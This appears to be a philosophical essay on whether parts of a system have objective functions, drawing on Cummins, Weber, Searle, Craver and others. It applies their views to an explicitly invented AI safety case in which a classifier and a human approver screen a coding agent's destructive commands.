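# Whether AI systems and the bodies that oversee them have objective functions

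## What a function is and why safety claims depend on functions

The function of a thing is what it is for, or what it contributes to a larger system, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. Biologists ascribe functions to organs, and engineers ascribe them to components. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence do much the same when they say that a program is there to block dangerous outputs, or that a safety board is there to stop unsafe releases. A statement that a thing has a particular function is called a function ascription. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about what, if anything, makes function ascriptions true. The disagreement matters in practice because developers use these ascriptions as premises when they argue that an AI system is safe.

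Artiga (2016) observes in *New Perspectives on Artifactual and Biological Functions* that we mostly ascribe functions to biological traits, artefacts and social entities. His examples are the gallbladder, which stores bile, the fridge, which preserves food, and the white smoke that announces a new pope. He also warns against assuming that a theory that works for organs will also work for artefacts. The warning matters here because the safeguards around an AI system include software, people, documents and committees.

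### Effects, capacities and purposes

A thing's functions are at most some of its effects, and a theory of function has to explain which ones. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but the noise is not one of its functions, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* points out. Frequency does not explain the difference, since a heart thumps about as often as it pumps. Usefulness does not explain it either, since it is useful that noses hold up glasses, but few people would call that the function of a nose.

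A capacity is what a thing can do, even if it never does it. The philosopher Cummins (1975) notes in *Functional Analysis* that something may be capable of pumping even if it never works as a pump and pumping is not its function. In his example, a worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them helps explain how the line makes its product. If the same line makes a second product, an ability that was irrelevant to the first may be the worker's function with respect to the second.

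It is less clear whether a thing can have a function without the capacity to perform it. Cummins thinks it cannot, at least for the kind of function that interests scientists. On his view, if a part's function is to pump, it must be able to pump in that system. He allows in a footnote that people sometimes say a device's function is to prevent accidents even when it cannot prevent them, but he thinks they are then referring to somebody's intention. Artiga mentions amulets against the evil eye, which people go on making for a job that no amulet has ever been able to do. A safety measure that never worked would be in the same position.

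A purpose, in the ordinary sense, is an end that somebody has in view. Functions and purposes often coincide in artefacts, since people make saws to cut wood, but they can also differ. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed and stuck there upright. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so its function is to tell the time, though nobody put it there for any purpose. A heart has a function without even a user who has that end in view. Tugby, in *Teleology*, a book on ends and goals in nature, treats function, goal and purpose as related ideas that all involve means and ends. But he does not take scientists who offer functional explanations to imply that every goal-directed system is an agent with purposes.

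A part has its function relative to some capacity or condition of the system that contains it. That capacity or condition can be called a goal state. The circulation of oxygen through the body is a goal state for the heart, and it would be one even if nobody had ever wanted it or thought about it.

### Malfunction

A thing malfunctions when it fails to perform its function. Artiga contrasts kidneys, which have a function and so can malfunction, with whirlpools. However oddly a whirlpool behaves, it cannot malfunction, because there is nothing it ought to do.

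A list of an organ's effects cannot show that the organ is malfunctioning. Suppose a physiologist writes down everything a diabetic's pancreas does: it takes up space, uses oxygen, releases digestive enzymes and releases very little insulin. She then makes the same list for a healthy pancreas. The lists differ, but neither shows which organ is the standard and which falls short of it. Adding that the first organ produces too little insulin does not help, because "too little" already assumes a standard. A kneecap produces no insulin, and that is not a failure. She has to know what the pancreas is for before she can tell which missing effect counts as a failure.

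According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), most philosophers who try to explain biological functions without appeal to minds want their account to preserve this difference between function and malfunction. They also want it to exclude accidental usefulness, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. Neither requirement is universally accepted. Cummins rejects the first. On his view, a heart with a hole in it that can no longer circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so. Applied to safety equipment, this would mean that an alarm that stops working no longer has a function to fail at. That is an uncomfortable way to talk about alarms, but the discomfort alone does not show that the view is wrong.

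### Four sources of function

Philosophers have proposed several things that might give a part its function, and four of them matter for AI systems and the bodies that oversee them.

A part has a causal-role function if it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, which is roughly Cummins's analysis. On this view, pumping is a function of the heart because it helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

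A part's selected-effect function is what earlier parts of its kind did that led to their selection, and so explains why the part is there now. In Artiga's example, kidneys have the function of filtering waste from the blood because natural selection favoured kidneys that did so. A kidney that can no longer filter anything still has that function.

A thing has a design function if its designers, deployers or users intend it for a certain use. A new invention can therefore have a design function without any history of selection. Artiga observes that the first telephone already had the function of transmitting sound.

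A person, body or document has a status function if people collectively accept that it has one. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle writes that a twenty-euro note or a president can perform their functions only as long as people keep recognising their status, whereas a pocket knife works because of its physical structure.

The same thing can have more than one of these functions, and they may differ. A company may buy a camera to deter thieves (its design function) and find that it contributes only to settling parking disputes.

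### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A company deploys a coding agent, an AI system that writes commands and runs them on customers' servers. Some commands are destructive, such as those that delete a database or wipe a disk. Customers occasionally ask for destructive commands, so the goal state is that none runs without authorisation.

The arrangement has five parts. The model, the trained AI system, produces the commands. A classifier, a separate program that labels commands as destructive or harmless, blocks those it labels destructive but misses 5% of the destructive ones. A human approver reviews the commands the classifier passes and can reject them, but he misses 10% of the destructive commands that reach him. A written deployment policy sets the conditions the company must meet before it releases a new version of the agent. A safety board can refuse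 the release. The policy and the board apply only before the agent is in use, so neither screens individual commands.

Suppose that the model produces 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands over some long period. The classifier blocks 950 of them and passes 50. The approver rejects 45 of the 50, and 5 run. In general the share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

or one in 200. The multiplication is legitimate only because the 10% refers to the commands that the classifier has already missed. If the company had measured the approver on an ordinary mixture of destructive commands, the figure might be too favourable, since the commands that fool a classifier may also be the ones that a tired human finds hard to recognise.

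The goal state is not fully achieved, so any safety claim the company makes must be weaker than "no unauthorised destructive command ever runs". But the approver makes a large difference, because without him 50 of the commands would have run instead of 5.

### A function ascription as a premise

Companies in this position increasingly face demands to show that their systems are safe, and one way to do so is with a safety case. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that a safety case consists of a precise claim that explains what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The method comes from older industries. Buhl and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, whose *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Under that definition, the argument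 must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for the coding agent with the approver at his desk would therefore not cover the same agent on a night when he is away.

Buhl and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced AI systems, but a simple one for the invented company is easy to sketch. The claim is that, in normal operation, fewer than one in 100 of the unauthorised destructive commands the model produces will run on a customer's server. The evidence is the tests that measured the two miss rates. The argument is that the classifier blocks most of these commands and the approver catches what the classifier misses, so very few remain.

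"The approver catches what the classifier misses" is a function ascription, and the argument uses it as a premise. Taken literally, it is false, because he lets one in ten through. The company would still stand by it, just as a physician would still say that hearts pump blood after meeting a patient whose heart pumps badly. The approver also adds several minutes to every job, rejects some harmless commands, and gives the company a name to put on an incident report. The sentence leaves out these effects and picks out only the catching, which it places in a system with the classifier and connects with the goal state. It also implies a standard. If he began to approve everything unread, a reader of the safety case would say that he was failing at his job, not just that his habits had changed.

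The numbers give the size of the approver's contribution, and a careful safety case would state them. But the company couldn't avoid ascribing a function to him by deleting the sentence about his function and keeping only the multiplication. Saying that his rejections reduce the share of unauthorised commands that run, within this arrangement, already ascribes a causal-role function to him. Without the sentence, the company would lose the standard against which he can fall short. It would also still have to explain why it measured how often he catches destructive commands and not, say, how many minutes he adds to a job, and the natural explanation is that he is there to catch them.

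So it matters whether the premise is true or false regardless of who asserts it, or whether that depends on how the speaker chooses to describe the system. Some of the relevant facts don't depend on the speaker. The approver rejected 45 of 50 commands, and a regulator who counted would get the same result as the company. But the company's sales manager might describe the system as a way to finish customers' jobs quickly, in which the approver mainly causes delay. A lawyer might describe it as a way to make sure that an identifiable person has signed off on each command, which the approver could do just as well without reading them. Both descriptions fit the same events as the description in the premise.

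If the approver's function depends only on how he is described, the company can assert the premise and the regulator can deny it without either being mistaken, and the safety case rests partly on a choice of words. Searle's view of functions suggests this, since he holds that creatures with minds impose functions on objects. But if there is a fact about what the approver is for, or about what he contributes, a reviewer can find that the company got it wrong. Tugby requires any adequate theory of function to specify what in the world makes true function claims true, and the premise about the approver is a fair test of whether a theory does this.

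An intermediate possibility is that the premise may be incomplete as stated, just as "the train is late" is incomplete without a timetable. The full premise would be that the approver catches what the classifier misses in a system with specified parts, relative to the goal state that no unauthorised destructive command runs. That longer statement might well be true or false for everyone. But the speaker would still have chosen the parts and the goal state, and we would still need to ask whether any reason or fact favours that choice over its rivals or whether it is arbitrary. Safety engineers already face a version of this problem. Buhl and colleagues list how to specify the top-level claim of a safety case as an open question.

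## Functions as contributions to a larger system

Cummins contributed much to the idea that a claim about a part's function is incomplete until it specifies a system and a goal state, which he reached through a dispute about explanation. Around 1960 the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel had assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins objected that nobody can infer from the circulation of the blood that an animal has a heart, because an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. He therefore held that a part's function explains what the system containing it can do, as the heart's pumping explains how the body moves oxygen around.

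### Cummins's analysis

Let s be a system with the capacity to ψ, let x be one of its parts, and let A be an analytical account of how s manages to ψ. Relative to A, the function of x in s is to φ if and only if

1. x can φ in s, and
2. A explains the capacity to ψ appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Heart | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
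| x | the part | the heart | the classifier |
| φ | what the part does | pump blood | block commands it labels destructive |
| s | the containing system | the circulatory system | the company's five-part arrangement |
| ψ | what the system can do | carry oxygen, food and waste around the body | do customers' jobs while running very few unauthorised destructive commands |
| A | the explanation | the heart pushes the blood, the vessels carry it, the valves keep it moving one way | the classifier blocks most of these commands and the approver rejects most of the rest |

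An analytical account breaks a capacity into simpler ones and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original capacity. Cummins calls this exercise "programmed", meaning that one could draw its organisation as a flow chart. The coding agent's flow chart is short, running from the model through the classifier to the approver. Not every explanation works like this. We explain why a cork rises in water by applying Archimedes' principle, which holds for everything that floats, and we have no reason to assign functions to the cork's parts.

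The words "appropriately and adequately" matter because an analysis can be true without establishing a function. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up the noise of circulation, whose tempo the heartbeat sets. Cummins does not want this to show that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound. He holds that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's capacity, differ from it in kind, and need complicated organisation to produce it. The analysis of the noise does badly by these measures because it explains a noise by other noises. An account that says a brick wall keeps out the rain because each brick keeps out its share would do badly for the same reason.

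The coding agent's safeguards fall in between. Labelling a piece of text is simpler than protecting a server and different in kind, but two barriers in a row involve little organisation. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line, and that talk of functions makes less sense as organisation matters less.

The analysis does not require the capacity to be good for anyone. Cummins points out that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still say that their wings have the function of enabling them to fly. In the same sense, a stolen password can have a function in a burglary.

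### How the parts fit together

Craver (2001) argues in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* that Cummins says too little about what organisation is. He therefore restricts the analysis to mechanisms, which are collections of parts and activities that work together to produce some regular change. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin or exchanging one spoonful for another leaves its volume the same, whereas exchanging a heart for a kidney stops the circulation. The parts of a mechanism interact, and they have to be in the right places and act in the right order and at the right speed. To state a part's mechanistic role function is to say how it fits into this organisation.

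For the coding agent, this adds conditions that a flow chart may not show. An approver with excellent judgement can't stop a command if he reads it a minute after it has run. A classifier placed between the model and a test server protects nobody if customers' commands take another route, even if its labels are as accurate as before.

Craver also separates what a part does on its own from what it does in context. On its own, the heart contracts. It can expel blood only if it contains blood, and it can pump blood around the body only if vessels are in the right places. Similarly, the classifier on its own only produces labels, and other software has to turn a label into a blocked command. A test report that the classifier correctly labels 95% of destructive commands therefore describes only what the classifier does on its own. A statement of its function also has to cover what it does in context.

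### Weber's four-place predicate

Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, generalises Cummins's analysis. He writes a function ascription as

F(X, G, S, φ),

which means that, with respect to goal state G, the function of X in system S is to φ. The ascription is true if and only if S's having G depends on X's φ-ing. G can be a capacity of a subsystem, such as the circulation of the blood, or a condition of the whole organism, such as its ability to survive. If G is the fitness of the organism's ancestors, and this explains why the organism has the part, Weber thinks that the formula even covers selected-effect functions. He allows that other parts may also be necessary for G, and he leaves out the environment for simplicity.

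Cummins makes a function relative to an explanation, A. An explanation may be adequate for one audience and useless to another, so such a function may look relative to somebody's interests. Weber hopes to answer Searle by replacing A in the formula with a dependence that either holds or does not.

Weber also holds that a function ascription without a goal state is neither true nor false. As evidence, he mentions that biologists sometimes disagree about functions when they agree about all the other facts, which would make sense if they had different goal states in mind. In the same way, the company's sales manager and the regulator need not be contradicting each other about what the approver is for.

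The company has to choose its goal state with some care. Rejecting destructive commands is a function of the approver relative to the condition in the safety case, that fewer than one in 100 unauthorised destructive commands run, because the arrangement meets that condition and would not meet it without the approver. If the goal state were that no such command runs, rejecting them would not count as a function, because some do run, and a state the arrangement never reaches cannot depend on what the approver does.

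### What the dependence consists in

Weber considers five relations that "depends" might stand for. He sets aside supervenience because he wants a part's activity to help explain the goal state. Fitness may supervene on physical properties, meaning that two organisms with the same physical properties in the same environment cannot differ in fitness, but this does not explain why either of them is fit.

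A part-whole relation or mechanistic constitution seems to fit better than causation, the obvious candidate. The heart causes blood to flow, but Weber finds it odd to say that pumping causes the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen, partly because the pumping and the capacity exist at the same time. A part-whole relation seems closer because pumping is part of the activity of circulating. Mechanistic constitution holds when the organised activities of certain parts make up a larger process, as the opening and closing of channels in a nerve cell's membrane make up the cell's electrical signal.

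Pumping is hardly a part of a goal state such as fitness, so Weber suggests that the relation there is grounding, a non-causal relation in which one fact holds because another does. For example, the sentence "Socrates is pale" is true because Socrates is pale, but his paleness does not cause the sentence to be true. Weber sees no need to choose among these four relations, since different functions may involve different ones.

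He writes only about biology, but the same relations help to clarify the company's safeguards. When the approver rejects a command, the rejection causes it not to run. The approver's reviewing over the whole year is a large part of the screening itself, so it helps to constitute, rather than cause, the arrangement's standing capacity to keep the share below one in 100.

The safety board may refuse a version of the agent weeks before anyone would have used it. The refusal affects the share of destructive commands that run, but only because customers then get a different version. This is ordinary causation, with the cause well before the effect. The relation would be constitution if the goal state were that every version gets an independent review before release, because the board's work is that review.

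The deployment policy is a document, and it affects commands only if people act on it. But suppose it permits the release of any version that passes a certain test, and a new version passes. The release then complies partly because of the policy's wording, and this "because" is not causal. The policy would therefore contribute to the goal state that every release complies through grounding, and to the goal state that few destructive commands run through causation. It could contribute to the first but not the second if the company would have run the same tests and made the same decisions without it.

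### Testing by removal

If a part has a function of this kind, the goal state should suffer when the part stops φ-ing. Craver notes that researchers test claims about a part's role by adding, removing, moving and substituting parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) adds that they may stimulate a part and watch the system, or activate the whole system and watch the part. The company could do all of this on a copy of a customer's server, with commands it had planted there. The invented figures would then look like this.

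| Barriers at work | Commands that run, out of 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and approver | 5 | 0.5% |
| Classifier alone | 50 | 5% |
| Approver alone | 100 | 10% |
| Neither | 1,000 | 100% |

Disabling the approver raises the share tenfold and disabling the classifier raises it twentyfold, so both contribute, and the classifier contributes more. In percentage points, however, the size of each contribution depends on what else is in place. The approver removes 4.5 points when the classifier is working and 90 points when it is not. He reduces the share by a factor of ten in both cases because the calculation assumes that he always misses one destructive command in ten.

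A real test would have to check this assumption, because the 10% in the third row could be too high or too low. With the classifier off, the approver would face twenty times as many destructive commands. Many of them would be easier to recognise, but he would also have more to read.

The test's result also depends on what the company disables. Suppose the software holds every command until somebody approves it, and the company tests the approver's contribution by sending him home. Nothing runs, so the share of destructive commands that run falls to zero, and he appears to have been the source of the danger. Weber's condition concerns X's φ-ing, not X's presence, so the right test removes only the approver's rejections, for instance by approving every command automatically.

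Philosophers still disagree about what such experiments establish when the dependence is constitutive. In later work Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. But the usual theory of experiments requires the experimenter to change one thing without directly changing the other, and nobody can change a whole process without changing some of the activities that make it up. Kistler (2025) reports in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the proposed test therefore cannot be satisfied as stated.

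The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution, which is to count a part as a component if it lies on the causal path between the mechanism's input and its output. The approver fits this criterion well, since the model's command goes to him before it either runs or does not run.

### When either barrier would be enough

Weber acknowledges in a footnote that functional equivalents, different things that can do the same job, are a problem for his condition. When a dialysis machine regulates a patient's water and salts, that regulation does not depend on her kidneys, yet regulating water and salts still seems to be their function. He thinks there are several ways to deal with the problem but does not choose one.

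Safety engineers create such cases on purpose whenever they install a backup. If the classifier and the approver are both perfect, the company can disable either one and the other will still catch everything, so neither has a function under the simple dependence condition. But if the company removed both for that reason, all 1,000 commands would run.

Barriers don't have to be perfect for this to happen. Suppose the company claimed only that fewer than 12% of the commands run. Either barrier alone would be enough, so neither would have a function relative to that goal state. If the limit were 6%, the classifier alone would be enough but the approver alone would not, so only the classifier would have a function. The company could therefore deprive its approver of a function by weakening its claim, even if he did the same work as before.

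Cummins had used a similar case against Nagel, who analysed functions as necessary conditions. A person with a healthy right kidney can do without the left one, but the left one still has the function of removing waste. Cummins thought his own approach could handle such cases easily, because it only requires that the part appear in a good account of the system's capacity. Both kidneys would appear in a good account of how the body removes waste, since both are filtering.

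Two perfect barriers in a row are harder to handle on this account than two kidneys, which both filter blood. The classifier blocks every destructive command before the approver sees it, so we can explain why none runs without mentioning the approver. The approver is relevant only if we want to explain a different capacity, such as the arrangement's ability to stay safe when the classifier breaks down.

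One repair is to build that thought into the dependence condition, so that a part has a function if the goal state would depend on it with the other barrier switched off. Switching off either the classifier or the approver would make the goal state depend on the other, so both have functions.

The drawback is that someone must specify which other parts to hold off, and the function then depends on how the system would behave in circumstances that may never arise. Cummins made a similar complaint about duplicated mechanisms in the brain. He argued that we can often say what they do without being able to specify the conditions under which each would be necessary, and that those conditions are not the normal ones anyway. Casini and Baumgartner likewise say that which parts are responsible for a phenomenon depends on the background conditions in place. Holding off a barrier changes those conditions.

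The repair also assigns functions easily. A customer's administrator might happen to watch her screen and stop any deletion she saw. If we suppose that neither of the company's barriers is working, she gains a function too, unless she is outside the system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal, which does not mention holding anything off. Some philosophers count something as a component if it is a non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if another mechanism would also have been sufficient. The classifier and the approver are each non-redundant if they belong to separate mechanisms, but each is again redundant if they form a single one. Whether they count as components therefore depends on how we count mechanisms, which the barriers themselves do not determine.

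The other repair is to let a probability depend on the part. Suppose that each barrier works perfectly except when it is out of action, which happens 1% of the time, and that the two break down independently. A destructive command then runs with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. If the company removes either barrier, the probability rises to one in 100. Each barrier therefore has a function even though, on most days, removing it would change nothing. The awkward thresholds disappear as well, because what matters is the chance that a command runs and not whether that chance stays below some limit.

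This repair doesn't help with barriers that never fail, since the probability stays at zero when one of them is removed. It also requires a source for the probabilities, and multiplying them gives the wrong result if the barriers tend to fail together. Finally, it counts trivial contributions as functions. If good coffee makes the approver very slightly more alert, the coffee machine lowers the probability that a destructive command runs. We can require a minimum contribution, but then we have to specify the minimum and justify it.

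The probability version seems better for real safeguards, because none of them is perfect and a company can estimate how often they fail. In practice, though, the two repairs are largely compatible. A good classifier leaves so few destructive commands for the approver that the company might wait years to learn his miss rate. The quickest way to estimate it is to test him with the classifier turned off.

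### No standard of failure

Suppose the approver starts approving every command without reading it. A removal test would then show that his presence makes no difference. He can still reject commands, but because he never does, his rejections can no longer be part of an explanation of how the arrangement works. He therefore no longer has a function relative to the company's goal state.

Like Cummins's analysis, Weber's does not make this a failure on the approver's part. The goal state only determines which contributions count, and it may be a state that nobody wants, so it does not supply a standard. Weber accepts this consequence for biology, where he believes functions involve no norm beyond the fact that a part may fail to do what it is disposed to do. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disagrees and argues that explanations of how bodies operate also use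 a notion of normal, proper function that differs from Cummins's.

Craver shows how the causal-role account might describe a part as broken. We can recognise a broken kidney as a kidney by its position, shape and connections, and then say what kidneys contribute to the kind of system we are studying when it works as it "generally or preferably" does. "Preferably" makes the standard depend on somebody's preference, and "generally" makes it depend on what most parts of that kind do. Relying on what most parts do may be tolerable for kidneys, since most of them filter blood. But if most human approvers in the industry approve commands without reading them, an approver who does the same meets that standard.

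## The argument that functions exist only relative to an observer

The causal-role account has no standard of its own by which a part can fail, and Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, has an explanation for this. Standards come from values, he thinks, and nature contains no values apart from those that minds bring to it. Functions are therefore something that people assign to things, even to hearts. His argument takes about a page, and it comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

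1. Nobody can discover a function in nature without already having assigned a value to something, such as survival.
2. Beyond the causal facts, there are no further natural facts for a function to consist in.
3. Values exist only because minds hold them.
4. So functions exist only relative to minds.

Searle accepts as plain facts that hearts pump blood and that the moving blood helps keep animals alive. But he argues that when we call pumping the heart's function, we place these facts in a system of values in which survival counts as good. He supports this by imagining that our values changed while the facts about hearts and tumours stayed the same. If we thought that nothing mattered more than glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better hearts. If we valued death and extinction above all, a function of cancer would be to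 speed death.

His other main evidence is the vocabulary of success and failure. We speak of diseased hearts and better hearts, but we call one stone better than another only when we want it for something, such as a paperweight. Searle (2006) later said in *Social Ontology* that this was the argument he found conclusive. In his view, functions are roughly "causes that serve a purpose", and the purpose has to come from somewhere. He also remarked that his theory of money and governments would survive without the claim that all functions are observer-relative, so one can accept that theory while rejecting his view of hearts.

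### Facts that depend on minds

Searle does not conclude that function claims are matters of opinion. He distinguishes two senses of "objective", one for statements and one for things. A statement is epistemically objective if its truth does not depend on anyone's feelings or point of view. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is epistemically objective, while "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is epistemically subjective. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists independently of any mental state, as mountains do. Pains are ontologically subjective because they exist only if somebody feels them. All four combinations are possible, and the first three examples in this table are his.

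| | Truth does not depend on opinion | Truth depends on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| About something that exists without minds | Mount Everest has snow near its summit | Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney |
| About something that exists only because of minds | This piece of paper is a five-dollar bill | Five-dollar bills are ugly |

A banknote is money only because people treat such pieces of paper as money, but a shopkeeper who denies that it is money is wrong. Searle's rough test for whether a feature depends on minds is to ask whether it could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He exempts people's attitudes themselves from the test. He writes that a God looking at the world from outside would see no screwdrivers, but would see people treating certain objects as screwdrivers.

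A function claim in a safety case could be a matter of fact even if Searle's argument were sound. The argument challenges only the idea that the claim would still be true in a world without people, and no safety case depends on that. A practical difficulty remains, because Searle's account does not settle whose values give a system's parts their functions when a sales manager and a regulator want different things from it. This difficulty rarely arises with money, because nearly everyone in a country has the relevant attitudes.

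### Interests and values

Two weaker claims resemble Searle's. For Cummins, parts have functions relative to a capacity, and the analyst's interests determine which capacity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel had already held in 1961 that we always attribute a function relative to a goal state of the larger system. Neither claim requires anyone to value the capacity or goal state. A pathologist may analyse how a tumour kills because she wants to prevent it. Weber reports that a referee thought Searle's argument repeated Cummins's. Weber himself thinks Searle adds a further challenge, because Searle also holds that talk of functions describes no natural facts beyond the causal ones.

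Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival" because it ultimately relies on an observer's decisions about what matters or is of interest in the system. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, explains that on Craver's view, researchers first decide what the whole system is doing, which also helps to determine which entities and activities belong to the mechanism. They are then no longer free to assign functions to the parts as they like. If they have chosen to study circulation, the facts about vertebrates determine that the heart contributes to it by pumping and that the gallbladder doesn't contribute.

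Searle's account of functions has a similar structure to Craver's, since Searle agrees that we can discover what the heart does for survival once we value survival. But Craver's observer supplies a decision about what to explain rather than a value, and people can decide to explain things they regard with indifference or horror.

### Testing the premises

The premise about values concerns how we discover functions, so it does not show that functions exist only relative to an observer. Nobody would have measured the distance to the sun without wanting to know it, but the distance does not depend on anyone's curiosity. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the premise that a function does not exist unless somebody holds the relevant value.

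In that form the premise is doubtful. Garson says that when tumours resist immune therapy by changing which proteins they produce, the resistance has a function for the tumour and not for the patient. The oncologists who study it do not value the tumour's survival, and the tumour has no mind and so cannot value anything. Searle comes close to allowing such cases. He discusses the claim that money has a hidden function, to maintain the power relationships in a society, and says that it would be true if money's unintended effects served some purpose, even one that the speaker did not share. If the speaker need not share the purpose, and nobody has it in the tumour's case, the premise amounts to little more than the claim that somebody must specify an outcome.

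Weber replies that once someone has specified a goal state, the truth of a function ascription doesn't depend on anyone's values. Relative to death, speeding death is a function of some tumours, and this is true for both oncologists and a cult that welcomes death. Relative to circulation, the heart's function is pumping, and it would still be pumping if all of humanity took up worship by thumping, though physiologists might then study heart sounds more and blood flow less. On Weber's view, interests determine which truths are worth knowing, and scientists ignore most truths about most things. He thinks that Searle and Cummins both commit a fallacy when they infer that functions depend on minds from the existence of more than one possible goal state.

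The premise that functions involve no facts beyond causal ones is weaker support for observer-relativity than it appears because, as Weber points out, functions that were just causes would still be as real as causes. He also denies that every function ascription states a causal relation, since the dependence may instead be constitution or grounding. One can still ask why we need the word "function" if more specific words would do. Weber compares it with "cause". If we know that Billy shattered the window, we learn nothing more by hearing that he caused it to shatter. Some philosophers conclude that cases of causation have nothing in common, but they keep the word because it is useful for generalising. "Function" may be useful to biologists for the same reason.

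Searle poses a dilemma for accounts like this. If we define functions in terms of causes, he asks, what is functional about them? If we define them in terms of survival or health, we have brought in values that we hold. The objection about survival is weak, because we can mention survival in a definition without recommending it. The objection about causes is stronger, because things can malfunction. Searle says that a safety valve has the function of preventing explosions even if it is so badly made that it never prevents one. No statement about what depends on the valve captures this, and Weber does not try to capture it. His reply therefore defends the claim that the coding agent's approver helps to keep destructive commands off customers' servers, but not the claim that the approver is supposed to do so.

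Searle gives another argument for the role of minds, which he calls perhaps decisive. Oars are for rowing, and to row is to push against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point. But he says that replacing "rowing" with this description makes the statement about what oars are for false. In his view, causal statements remain true under such substitutions, while statements about beliefs and desires typically do not. He therefore takes the failure as a sign that function statements involve minds. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because statements about necessity fail the same test. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been only six. The substitution fails here too, yet this does not show that arithmetic depends on observers.

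The remaining premise is that values depend on minds, which Weber grants for the sake of argument while noting that it is controversial. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, rejects a similar view about rights. If human rights existed only through collective acceptance, he argues, a society so degenerate that nobody respected them would contain no human rights to respect. Someone who agrees with Miller can say that wiping a hospital's records is bad whatever anyone thinks, so the goal of preventing it has value independent of anyone's attitudes. It would be unwise to rest a safety case on that view, because philosophers have not settled the question and a regulator has to decide about the coding agent anyway.

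### Screwdrivers and coconut openers

Searle's view is more plausible for tools than for hearts. An object is a screwdriver, he writes, only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, objects that Searle never gives an adequate sufficient condition for being a screwdriver. Searle explains why we do not doubt that something is a screwdriver by appealing to the physical features that let it work as one. But a coin has features that let it turn some screws, and Searle agrees that a coin is not a screwdriver. His account needs to distinguish a thing's proper function from an accidental one. The designer's intention might provide that distinction, but Kroes asks why designers should have more say than users or producers.

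Kroes also considers, but ultimately rejects, the view that people's attitudes add only a label to an object's function. If we ignore broken tools, "this object has the function of driving screws" seems to mean only that its structure allows it to drive screws under suitable conditions. But a screwdriver can wear out, becoming a bad screwdriver and eventually not a screwdriver at all. Kroes doubts that anyone can say which of these an object is without judging how well it ought to work, and such judgements involve purposes. An adequate account would have to combine physical structure with intention, but Kroes does not say how.

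Miller calls the claim that artefacts are observer-relative "either false or trivial". It is false if it is about what observers believe. Members of a hippie community who take drugs and see an ice-cream cone as a screwdriver do not turn it into one. Nor does an artefact's function depend on anyone believing that it works. Miller imagines that Robinson Crusoe designs an implement for opening coconuts but has become so pessimistic that he thinks it cannot work. Man Friday opens coconuts with it, but Crusoe has given him a hallucinogenic drug, and Friday believes that he fails every time. The implement is for opening coconuts and does open them, although nobody believes that it does. Miller accepts that artefacts require intentions, but considers it trivial to call them subjective for this reason, since all intentions are subjective states.

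The Crusoe example helps to show whose attitudes matter, though it does not refute Searle, who counts making a thing for a purpose as one way to give it a function. If the coding agent's classifier has the design function of blocking destructive commands, that is because the people who built or installed it intended it to block them. A regulator who reads the safety case is only an observer, and her beliefs cannot give the classifier this function or take it away. The builders' intention gives the classifier its design function but does not make it block anything.

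### Too many functions

In his reply to Searle, Weber places no limit on what can serve as a goal state, which implies that there may be infinitely many functions. He accepts this and adds only that few of them are scientifically interesting.

Garson uses myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disorder that leads to paralysis, to show why this is hard to accept. The disorder disrupts acetylcholine receptors, which help muscles contract by responding to a chemical signal from the nerves. Garson objects that, on a causal-role theory, researchers interested in the disorder would be entitled to say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptor. He thinks the paralysis happens when something prevents the receptor from doing its job.

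The obvious restrictions do not exclude such cases. Cummins requires the system to be complex enough to need this kind of explanation. Garson agrees that this requirement may explain why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling. But it does not explain why the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord, lacks the function of producing anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing. Weber suggests, without insisting, that a goal state should be fairly stable, but paralysis can also be quite stable.

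The coding agent example also includes unwelcome functions. Of the 50 unauthorised destructive commands that reach the approver, he lets five through. By Weber's formula, letting commands through is one of his functions relative to the goal state that some customers lose their databases, because no customer would lose anything this way if he rejected them all.

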